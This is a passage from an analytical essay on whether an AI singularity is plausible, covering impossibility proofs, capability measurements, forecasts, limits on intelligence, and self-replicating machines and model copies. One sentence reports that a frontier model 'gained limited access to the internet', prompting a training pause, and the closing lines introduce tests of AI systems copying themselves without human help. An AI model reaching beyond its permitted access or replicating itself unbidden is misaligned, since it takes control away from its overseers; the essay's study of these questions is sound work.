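van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that nobody can create human-like or human-level AI in this way with realistic resources. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of how people behave in them. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, whose behaviour is human-like slightly more often than chance.

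If B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of human-like behaviours in situation s, the program A must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where n measures the size of the situations. For example, if people might do any of 10 things out of a possible 1,000, a random choice is human-like 1 per cent of the time, and A has to beat that by a margin ε. The margin can shrink as n grows, though not too quickly. Dr Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

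The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose some learning method always solves Dr Ingenia's problem in a reasonable time.
2. Take a set of data for which either a short program predicts every answer perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to find out which.
3. Give these data to the learning method as if they were situations and human behaviours.
4. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. If it beats chance, there was a pattern to find, and if it doesn't, there was none.
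5. This would be a fast solution to the task in step 2. But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the task is intractable, which means, on standard assumptions, that no method can solve every case without the cost exploding as the cases get larger. So the learning method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built within the next few decades will be "decoys" that look human-like until someone tests them properly.

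The problem is in the third step. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that the data in that step can follow almost any pattern, including patterns that never occur in human behaviour. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. Dr Ingenia needs only a method that can learn how people behave, and human behaviour has a lot of structure. For instance, a record of people's chess moves will follow the rules of chess.

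Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out things machines can already do. If one replaces "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" throughout, it implies that machines can't learn to recognize the objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of images, though they did so in 2012. It even implies that they can't learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes some patterns that no machine could learn. Guerzhoy replies that it is far from obvious that people can do this in their heads. If they use pen and paper, the data could include the intermediate steps, which might make the pattern easier to learn. He claims only that this proof fails to rule out human-level AI, not that such AI is possible.

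His objection is convincing. A language model learns from examples of human writing to predict people's words far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues also require behaviour that resembles ours, whereas the third premise requires only equal ability. A machine can design good bridges without making an engineer's typical mistakes. But they are right that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable.

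### Earlier predictions

Both enthusiasts and sceptics have a poor record of predicting progress in AI. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that machines would be able to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". In 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a Singularity by 2021. Chalmers observed in 2010 that many of these forecasts had not been obviously unreasonable at the time, and that their failure should make us more cautious. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

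The skeptic Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program of the day could play even at an amateur level, and two years later he lost a game to a program. Learning systems have since avoided his objection to hand-written rules. In 2011 the novelist Charles Stross argued that human-level AI was unlikely, partly because people would want specialized tools rather than machines with minds of their own. Companies have since found an enormous market for general-purpose systems that people use as tools.

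Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises. As a 12-year-old, he had tried to write a program that could hold a conversation. He finished the user interface but got stuck on the part that was supposed to understand the question. He thought researchers would have to answer many easier questions before they had any chance with the main one. Eighteen years after making his guess, he wrote about an AI system's proof of a conjecture named after him.

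In reply to Aaronson's post, Yudkowsky wrote that not knowing how to build AI is different from knowing that it is far away. Something people don't know how to do looks hard whether it is five years off or a hundred. This is a good reply to Aaronson's guess of centuries, but it is equally a reason to distrust guesses of a few years, including Yudkowsky's own.

### How long a task can AI complete?

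The most useful current evidence comes from tests of what AI systems can do. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon". Its researchers first record how long skilled people take to complete each of a range of tasks, and then have the model attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers fit a curve of roughly this form:

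p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the model's chance of success at a task, t is the time a person needs to do it, and β determines how steeply p falls as t increases. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and the model may finish much sooner.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth each year. If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working year (about 2,000 hours) after a little over six doublings, or by about September 2028.

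A 27-hour horizon may be less impressive than it sounds. A model with that horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length. In METR's original 2025 study, the horizon for 80 per cent success was about a fifth as long, and the same ratio today would give between five and six hours. The tasks are also largely about software, and the 27-hour figure is for tasks with answers that can be checked. Many jobs require people to persuade colleagues, handle physical objects or remember what a client wanted months ago, and a score on programming tasks is weak evidence of ability in any of these. However, METR finds that models are also improving on work that is hard to score, and that on coding and optimization tasks they usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

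### Getting easy things right every time

A model can do very hard things and still make mistakes that hardly any person would make. Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) looked for such mistakes with *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when an answer counted as correct only if the model was right consistently, on repeated tries and on close variants of the question.

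The difference matters most in long jobs. If a job has 50 steps and a worker gets each one right 97 per cent of the time, the chance of a perfect result is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. Workers who notice and correct their errors do much better. AI systems can often do this when they write software, because they can run the program and see whether it works. Noticing and correcting errors is harder when nothing signals a mistake.

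Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the remaining errors, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with those than with errors on questions about text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks show a model's best performance but hide its worst. The third premise requires AI to match people across intellectual tasks. AI is already far better than most people at mathematics and programming, but it is still less reliable and worse at some visual tasks. These gaps are serious, though neither looks like a permanent barrier.

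### Forecasts

Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects human-level AI within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026). He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether one trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can, at about 65 per cent before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

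An outside panel gave dates about two decades later. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among respondents with a view on the date, assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) said 2047.

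Part of the gap comes from the definitions. Legg's milestone requires only what typical people can do, while a single profession that is hard to automate could delay the panel's milestone for years. But rediscovering general relativity is also a very high standard, and Hassabis expects success much sooner, so the two sides must also disagree about the pace of progress. Fisher and Severini argue that such disputes are mainly about how technology develops over the long run, and that technical expertise doesn't settle them.

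Both forecasts should be discounted somewhat. Founders see unreleased models before anyone else, but they have companies to promote. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before most of the year's major results in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains that those results changed his mind, and that he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Others are less impressed by the same results. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Dates in the 2030s seem at least as reasonable as either extreme, and the third premise would be true on any of these forecasts.

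### What could prevent it

A defeater, in Chalmers's sense, stops people from using an ability they have. War, regulation, a shortage of chips or a decision to stop could also keep people from acquiring the ability, by halting the research that leads to it. But the third premise has no deadline, so merely delaying the research would not make it false.

A war could cause a long delay, because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips and replacing them would take years. A shortage of chips or electricity would also slow progress, though it would give researchers a stronger reason to find methods that need less computing power. Only a catastrophe that permanently destroyed technological civilization would be certain to make the premise false.

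Governments and companies have already interrupted the work. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). They were available again on 1 July. In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

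Competition makes longer pauses harder. Vinge argued in 1993 that the advantages of superhuman machines would be so great that people would do whatever it took to build them first. Fisher and Severini add that the belief that AI will transform the world increases this pressure, since anyone who holds it has a reason not to let a rival build the technology first. But a government that expects the technology to be disastrous has a reason to agree to a ban, provided it can check that others are complying. Such a ban would have to cover every country able to do the research and would become harder to enforce as computers got cheaper.

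## An unstated premise: machines can go far beyond human intelligence

The first three premises, that thinking is physical, that silicon can do it and that engineers will succeed, could all be true even if nothing can think much better than a gifted human. Machines might then still copy themselves and transform the economy, but they would soon reach the limit of self-improvement. The argument therefore needs the further claim that intelligence can go far beyond the human level.

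### Methods that people can extend

Chalmers argues for the first step beyond the human level by way of extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems:

1. If people build human-level AI, they will do it by an extendible method.
2. If the method is extendible, they will soon be able to extend it.
3. Extending it will produce AI more intelligent than any human.
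4. Therefore, absent defeaters, AI more intelligent than any human will arrive soon after human-level AI.

The second and third steps follow from the definition of "extendible", so the argument depends on the first. That step is more demanding than it looks, because a method that improved every year until it reached the human level and then stalled would not count as extendible.

Copying a brain is a weak example because even a perfect copy would only match the original. A copy of a mediocre chess player's brain would play mediocre chess. If faster hardware or a redesign made it play better, the improvement would not come from better copying.

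Machine learning is a stronger example. Developers can add data, enlarge the network, train it for longer or change the learning algorithm, and none of these methods has an obvious limit at the human level. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives its rating as 5,135, compared with 3,800 for the human champion Shin Jinseo.

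A game of Go has a clear winner, which makes Go unusually easy to learn without human examples. Language models begin by imitating human writing, and imitation alone might leave them near the level of the writers. Training on tasks whose answers a computer can check avoids this limit, which helps to explain why AI has gone so far in mathematics. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord warns that performance may level off on tasks without such a check.

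In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) asks why anyone should expect to improve a learning algorithm soon after it reaches human level. He points out that learning algorithms often get stuck on a task and that no amount of tuning helps. Recent successes at the time had come largely from bigger networks and more data. But this premise doesn't depend on where the improvement comes from, and bigger networks and more data have improved AI greatly since 2016. Walsh's question is harder to answer for abilities that nobody knows how to score.

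### Speed, number and quality

A machine could outdo people by thinking faster, by working in large numbers or by having better thoughts. Speed is the simplest. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and someone who thought a thousand times as fast would have needed less than three days.

Walsh objects that speed is not intelligence. Adapting an example from Vinge, he says that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that nobody has done the experiment. He thinks a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decently, just as an old Intel 286 processor could recognize live speech if it ran fast enough. But someone would have to give the processor a suitable program, and a dog may have nothing equivalent. Walsh is probably right about dogs, but the singularity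 argument starts from machines that already match people, and people do solve harder problems when they have more time.

Thinking faster is less useful when new information doesn't arrive faster too. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considers an agent that speeds up while its surroundings don't. It can reflect longer on each observation, but it gets fewer observations per hour of its own thinking, and there may be a limit to how much it can work out from so little information. If the agent lives in a simulated world that speeds up along with it, it notices no change.

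Large numbers help most when a job can be divided into parts. Hutter expects a bigger society of machines to produce more inventions per year, but sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more individuals take part. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, won an internet game against more than 50,000 people who voted on their side's moves.

Quality is the hardest to define. As Hutter says, humans are more intelligent than dogs and not just faster, even if nobody can say exactly why. The most speculative part of the premise is that something could be as far above us in this respect as we are above dogs, but much of the argument would hold without it. Chalmers notes that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion. Thousands of machines that each thought like an excellent scientist, only a thousand times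 faster, would far outperform any human team on problems that mainly take thinking time, even if they never had an idea beyond human understanding.

### Many dimensions

Kevin Kelly denies that "smarter than humans" means anything, because intelligence has many dimensions. On The Technium, he adds the engineering argument that "you cannot optimize every dimension." He reasons that a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist, so he expects AI to be different from us rather than superior to us.

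Trade-offs like this apply when resources are fixed. The human brain evolved to run on about 20 watts, so more of one ability could easily mean less of another. A company that can add another building full of chips may be able to improve many of an AI system's abilities at once. Computers, like minds, vary along many dimensions, yet a current phone beats a 1990 desktop on speed, memory, weight and power use. A general system can also hand a problem to a specialist program, much as an accountant uses a calculator.

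Comparing machine and human intelligence does not require a single scale either. If a machine is at least as good as any person at every intellectual task and much better at most of them, it is ahead however one weights the tasks. Kelly draws an analogy to physical strength, where no single machine beats the average person at everything a body can do. That may be true, but industrial machines transformed the world anyway. Kelly's own list of possible minds even includes one that can create a greater mind, which can then create a still greater one.

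Kelly's objection does count against the idea that AI will pass the human level on a single day. AI models are already far better than most people at mathematics, yet they still make visual mistakes that hardly anyone would make. They will probably continue to pass us one ability at a time.

### An upper bound on intelligence

Hutter and Shane Legg define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn this into a score for an agent π:

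Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. V is how well the agent can expect to do there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. One ideal agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score. No computer could carry out AIXI's calculations, but its score still sets an upper bound on intelligence under this definition. Hutter observes that, at face value, this bound would make an intelligence explosion impossible.

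He uses games to show why it might not. A child can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and then no superintelligence can do better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but calculating it by brute force is infeasible, so players can keep improving without reaching it. People had studied chess for centuries before computers overtook them, and even the best players turned out to be well short of the limit. We can therefore know that a limit exists without knowing how far below it we are.

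Small differences near the top of a bounded scale can also matter a lot. Suppose one worker gets each step of a 1,000-step job right 99 per cent of the time and another 99.99 per cent. The first has a 0.004 per cent chance of making no mistakes, and the second a 90 per cent chance. Hutter makes a similar point about sport, where a fraction of a second can decide who wins everything. He doubts that humans are close to the upper bound but says he cannot rule it out.

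### Problems that resist computing power

Walsh argues from computational complexity that some problems get harder so quickly that even exponential improvement can't keep up. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has 19!/2 possible routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, and a 21st city multiplies that number by 20. A machine that tried every route would have to become 20 times faster to handle one more city in the same time. Other problems are undecidable, which means no program can solve every case, however fast it runs.

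*Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that such results usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases. Without trying every route, programmers have found the shortest tour of one set of 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest. Walsh knows that AI relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work, but says that their quality is limited too. He is right, but the same limits apply to human brains. The essay quotes Scott Aaronson's remark that machines would only need imperfect heuristics that are better than ours. Yampolskiy adds that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve undecidable problems. Walsh himself predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and is mainly arguing against the idea of runaway growth.

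Weather forecasting is a better example of a problem where more computing power brings little improvement. Thompson and colleagues report that the computing power of the US weather agency, NOAA, grew almost a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The average error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with an improvement of about a third of a degree. If that trend continued, halving the remaining error would take about 30,000 times as much computing power.

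Long-range forecasts are harder still, because small errors in the measured state of the atmosphere grow until the forecast is useless. Zhang and colleagues, in *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (2019), put the practical limit for the middle latitudes at about 10 days. Cutting the initial error to a tenth would extend that limit to roughly 15 days. Each further cut would add less time, because errors at the smallest scales grow fastest and then spread to larger ones.

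Better methods have improved weather forecasts where more computing power did not. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, note that AI models now beat the best physics-based models on many measures while using far less computing power. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the traditional two-week limit on forecasting. They adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 from GraphCast, an AI weather model, until each forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent, and in a smaller set of longer runs some skill lasted beyond 30 days.

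This shows that good starting conditions exist for GraphCast, but Vonich and Hakim found them by using the later weather, which a forecaster doesn't have. In a second AI model, the same starting conditions reduced the error by at most 21 per cent, so part of the gain probably came from compensating for GraphCast's own flaws. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also find that AI models generally lack the rapid growth of tiny errors seen in physics-based models, so the atmosphere inside an AI model may be easier to predict than the real one.

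A superintelligence might therefore be no better than we are at predicting whether it will rain on a particular day next year, though it could still be far better at designing roofs.

### Measuring the distance

Ord uses chess to show how much the apparent speed of progress depends on the scale. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a lead of D points corresponds, leaving draws aside, to odds of winning of

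10^(D/400) to 1.

Thompson and colleagues find that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year between 1957 and 2019. At that rate, a new program's advantage over an old one grows as follows:

| Years between the programs | Lead in Elo points | Odds of the newer program winning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 376 | 9 to 1 |
| 20 | 752 | 76 to 1 |
| 30 | 1,128 | 660 to 1 |

The lead in points grows linearly, while the odds grow exponentially. Both columns describe the same games, and neither scale is wrong.

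The choice of measure also affects claims about diminishing returns. Thompson and colleagues conclude that exponential increases in computing power produce only linear improvement. In chess, a tenfold increase goes with 242 extra Elo points, which multiply the odds of winning by about four. The return is still diminishing when measured in odds, but it sounds much less discouraging.

Chess has a natural way of ranking players, but Ord points out that people don't agree on what to rank when they compare intelligence, and that even an agreed ranking wouldn't show how far apart the ranks are. "Ten times as intelligent as a human" therefore has no definite meaning. It is safer to describe a superintelligence by what it could do, such as settling in a week a question that would occupy a scientific field for decades.

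The time horizons that METR measures have the same problem. Ord compares them to mean time between failures, an engineering measure that becomes infinite when a machine stops failing. An AI system with an infinite time horizon would complete METR's kinds of task perfectly, however long they were, but it might still lack creativity or be slow to learn anything new.

### Where the ceiling might be

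Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that could stop an intelligence explosion:

1. Intelligence itself: even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments, and cannot predict some chaotic systems or win every unbalanced game.
2. Resources: the solar system has only one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
3. Hardware: the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
4. Algorithms: the best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power.
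5. Training data: existing data contain little about some skills, especially those that people can't put into words.
6. The starting system: flaws in the first AI might halt progress before it reached any of the other limits.

An explosion could therefore end well below the limits of intelligence itself, and two explosions might end at different levels.

The first four ceilings don depend on humans, so it would be a strange coincidence if one of them lay just above our level of intelligence. The human brain has narrower limits, since it has to fit through the birth canal and run on the energy from a few meals a day. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper bound on intelligence. Nick Bostrom goes further and suggests that we are probably about the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilization, since we started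 one soon after becoming able to.

Walsh grants that there is no reason to think humans are near the limit of intelligence, but he sees equally little reason to think the limit must be far above us. He is right that none of this is proof. But in activities as demanding as chess, Go and research mathematics, people didn't know how far it was possible to surpass human performance until machines began to do it. Machines could very likely do substantially better than people in most other intellectual work too, though it is much less certain that they could be as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

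Training data and the starting system could more plausibly impose a ceiling near the human level, because both come from people. An AI that learned management entirely from the records of human managers might end up only slightly better than the best of them. To go further, it would have to learn from the results of its own decisions, which can take years to become clear. But even a machine that only equalled the best human in every field would surpass anyone who has ever lived, since nobody has time to master more than a few fields.

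## Fourth premise, first half: machines that copy themselves

The fourth premise is that intelligent machines could copy themselves and improve themselves. These are different abilities, since a machine could copy itself without ever making a better one. Copying is much easier to establish, and for software it is already routine. But in the 1940s it was an open question whether a machine could reproduce at all.

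### Von Neumann's proof

Factories are usually more complicated than the things they make, which suggests that a machine can only make something simpler than itself. If that were a law, each generation of machines would be cruder than the last. John von Neumann, the mathematician whose conversation with Ulam gave the Singularity its name, showed in lectures in 1948 and 1949 that there is no such law. His self-reproducing machine has four parts:

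- a constructor, which can build any machine from a description of it;
- a copier, which duplicates any description without interpreting it;
- a controller, which switches the other two on in the right order;
- a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller, written on a tape.

The controller first runs the constructor, which reads the tape and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. It then runs the copier, which copies the tape, and attaches the copy to the new machine. The new machine can now reproduce in the same way.

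Von Neumann had to avoid an infinite regress. If the tape had to describe the entire machine, including the tape, it would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another description, and so on, and no finite tape has room for that. In von Neumann's design, the tape describes everything except itself, and the machine uses it twice. The constructor follows the tape as instructions for building the new machine. The copier duplicates the marks on the tape without interpreting them, so it doesn't need a description of the tape.

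The same trick works with words:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this instruction reproduces the whole line. The quoted words provide both the new instruction and the text for the next reader to copy.

Living cells also use their description twice, reading DNA to make proteins and separately copying it when they divide. Von Neumann worked out this double use several years before James Watson and Francis Crick discovered the structure of DNA.

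Von Neumann also wanted to know how machines could become more complicated over time. The tape can describe an extra device that plays no part in reproduction, and the machine then builds it along with everything else. If a copying error changes the device's description, every descendant inherits the change. A machine can therefore have offspring more complicated than itself, though most random changes to his detailed design break it.

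That detailed design is a pattern on an imaginary grid, in which each square has 29 possible states and changes according to its own state and those of its neighbours. Von Neumann left it unfinished, and nobody ran a complete version until Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento wrote one in 1995, with 32 states per square. Their machine's body occupies 6,329 squares and its tape 145,315, and it takes about 63 billion steps to reproduce. At a thousand steps per second this would have taken two years, so they published the machine without seeing it make a copy. Better software has since cut the time to minutes.

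The proof shows that self-replication is logically possible, but not that it is practical. On von Neumann's grid, turning empty squares into machine parts consumes nothing, whereas a physical machine needs metal, energy and a source of motors.

### Software, computers and whole industries

Copying an AI model means copying a file. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 consists of a trillion adjustable numbers, which take up about 500 gigabytes when compressed to four bits each. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer them in less than seven minutes. The copy works exactly as well as the original, but it needs a computer powerful enough to run it.

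Making more computers takes much longer than copying software. Each computer depends on mines, chemical plants, chip factories and power stations in many countries, where millions of people work. AI can help design computers and manage their production, but ordering more chips doesn't make an AI model a self-replicating machine, just as it doesn't make a company one.

A closed industrial system would make all of its own parts, including the machines that make the parts. Nobody has built one. RepRap, a 3D printer from the 2000s, can print many of its own plastic components, but people have to supply the motors and electronics and assemble it. In 1980 a NASA study group sketched a more ambitious system, a factory on the Moon that would grow from about 100 tonnes of starting equipment.

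An almost closed system grows very differently from a closed one, because the supply of parts it can't make limits its growth. Suppose each 100-tonne factory can make 95 tonnes of a new one, and people must deliver the other 5 tonnes. If they deliver 50 tonnes a year, at most ten new factories can start work each year, whether there are already ten or ten thousand, so growth is linear. Computer chips would probably be among the last parts that such a system became able to make.

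### One trained system becomes a workforce

It takes more than 20 years to raise and educate an engineer, and nobody can copy that engineer. Training an AI model is also slow and expensive, but its developers can then run many copies at once. They can use their best system in every position, move all the copies to a new problem overnight, and share one copy's notes with the rest. An AI system that matched one good researcher could therefore soon do the work of a large institute.

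The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff foresaw this in 1985. The paper in which he described computers designing ever faster computers also considers what Chalmers calls a "population explosion", a rapidly growing number of artificial AI researchers. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the formula that recent models use:

L = C × A.

L is the amount of AI labour, C is the computing power available for it, and A is how efficiently the AI uses that power. If researchers halve the computation needed to run a model, the workforce doubles without any new chips. Ord calls rapid growth of this kind a "labour explosion", because the workers become more numerous but not more intelligent.

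### How many copies?

The hardware used to train a model can later run copies of it, and a rough calculation shows how many. Suppose the model is dense, meaning that it uses all of its parameters (adjustable numbers) to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data.

1. To process one token, the model performs one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so running it takes about 2N operations per token.
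2. Training also has to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes roughly twice as much computation again. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for the whole run.
3. If the hardware performs that many operations again, it can produce 6ND/2N = 3D tokens. The size of the model cancels out.
4. With 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the amount Meta used for its Llama 3 models in 2024, this comes to 45 trillion tokens.
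5. If training took 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the same hardware can produce about 5.2 million tokens per second over the next 100 days.
6. At 50 tokens per second each, that is enough for about 104,000 copies.

Fifty tokens a second is around 37 English words a second, so each copy writes about 15 times as fast as a person speaks. It also works 168 hours a week instead of 40. But much of what it writes may be reasoning a person would do without words. Because of these differences, the number of copies does not equal the number of employees they could replace.

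The calculation assumes that the hardware runs the model as efficiently as it trained it, that every copy is always busy, and that the owners want no chips for customers or experiments. Its least realistic assumption is that copies only write. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, also has to read files, web pages and its own earlier work. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models three patterns of use, with 8, 25 and 128 tokens read for every token written. If reading a token takes as much computation as writing one, the 104,000 copies shrink as follows:

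| Tokens read per token written | Tokens written per second | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 million | 104,000 |
| 8 | 580,000 | 11,600 |
| 25 | 200,000 | 4,000 |
| 128 | 40,000 | 800 |

Operators can save the results of processing earlier text and reuse them, but this takes up memory, which is often scarcer than computing power. To write each token, the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips needs almost a millisecond to fetch Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of parameters, so fetching them for one copy at a time would be wasteful. The rack can serve many copies with a single fetch, but it must also fetch each copy's separate record of the text it has processed so far. In a simplified version of Epoch AI's model, a rack's total token output rises with the number of simultaneous requests, up to about 870 requests with 8,000 tokens of input each, or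 130 with 25,000.

Some changes since 2024 also affect the estimate. Many leading models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. This reduces the computation for training and for running a model by the same proportion, so the ratio of three doesn't change, but all the parameters still have to fit in memory. Developers also use much more computation for reinforcement learning, in which the model is trained on tasks that they can score. If this doubled the total computation for training and training still took 100 days, the developer would need twice as much hardware, which could then run twice as many copies.

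The number of copies is therefore between several hundred and a few hundred thousand, depending mainly on how much they have to read. Even several hundred would be a large research group, and it would be available as soon as training finished.

### Chips, power and factories

A company that wants more copies than its own hardware can run needs more chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* says the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, the Nvidia chip from 2022. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

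The capacity to run agents has grown faster than this. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that this capacity grew 4.6 times while computing power grew 2.6 times. The ratio suggests that the average chip became almost 80 per cent better at running agents per unit of raw computing power.

The number of agents that the world can run grows 4.6-fold a year, doubling about every five and a half months. This is much slower than copying a file, which takes minutes, but much faster than the growth of the human workforce, which is about 1 per cent a year. Once an AI system reached human level, its population could jump to whatever number the existing chips could run. After that, its growth would be limited by the supply of chips and improvements in efficiency.

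That first jump could be very large. Epoch AI estimates that the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power, could produce 20 billion tokens per second with Kimi K2.6 if requests were short, but only 500 million if they were very long. At 50 tokens per second per copy, that is enough for between 10 million and 400 million copies. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. Together, these agents could easily work more hours than all US knowledge workers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound at nearly two billion agents with cheap models.

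But no single developer could use all of this. Epoch AI notes that the top laboratories do not use much of the world's AI computing power, and they also have customers to serve. Epoch AI's figures from May suggest that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, around three times as fast as supply. Each extra copy that does AI research is then one fewer for paying customers, so the company gains only if the research is worth more to it than the income it gives up.

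Electricity is also a limit, though each copy needs less than might be expected. Suppose the model in the calculation above had 400 billion parameters. Training it in 100 days would take about 10,400 H100s running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, at up to 700 watts each. A data centre typically draws about twice as much power as its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so the total is about 15 megawatts. Shared among 104,000 copies, that is 140 watts each, seven times as much as a human brain uses. If each copy has to read 25 tokens for every one it writes, it needs 3.6 kilowatts, about as much as an electric oven. A hundred million such copies would need 360 gigawatts, whereas all the AI chips in the world draw tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Newer chips need much less energy for the same work, but utilities would still have to build a lot of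 power stations.

Factories are probably the tightest constraint. Li and Bye base their forecast on shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which they identify as the bottleneck in making AI hardware, and they add that building data centres may delay its use. A new chip factory usually takes several years to build. A workforce of AI engineers might shorten this by improving designs and schedules, but even a very large one would have to wait for concrete to set and machine tools to arrive.

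### Duplicated work and duplicated errors

A hundred thousand copies of one researcher are also less useful than a hundred thousand different researchers. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that many agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in capability. Economists already expect diminishing returns as more human researchers join a field, and identical researchers are especially likely to duplicate one another's work.

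If 100 researchers each choose at random from 100 promising approaches to a problem, they will try 63 of them on average, because some people choose the same one. Copies with the same training tend to favour the same approaches, so 100 copies might try only 10 or 20. A coordinator could avoid this duplication by assigning each copy a different approach, but could assign only approaches that somebody has thought of.

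Shared errors are harder to avoid. If three independent reviewers each miss 10 per cent of the mistakes in a proof or a program, all three will miss only 0.1 per cent. If the reviewers are copies that all miss the same mistakes, 10 per cent still get through. Real copies fall between these extremes, because language models' output is partly random and developers can give each copy different instructions. But if half of the mistakes that each copy misses are missed by every copy, adding more copies cannot reduce the share that gets through below 5 per cent.

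In mathematics and much of programming, a proof checker or a test can catch errors that every copy has missed. Large numbers of copies should therefore help most in these subjects, where AI is already strongest. For questions that only a long experiment can settle, a company would do better with several different models, or with some human reviewers, than with many copies of one model.

### Tests of replication without human help

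So far, people have done the copying or at least permitted it. Researchers have started to test whether an AI system could make and maintain copies of itself on its own.

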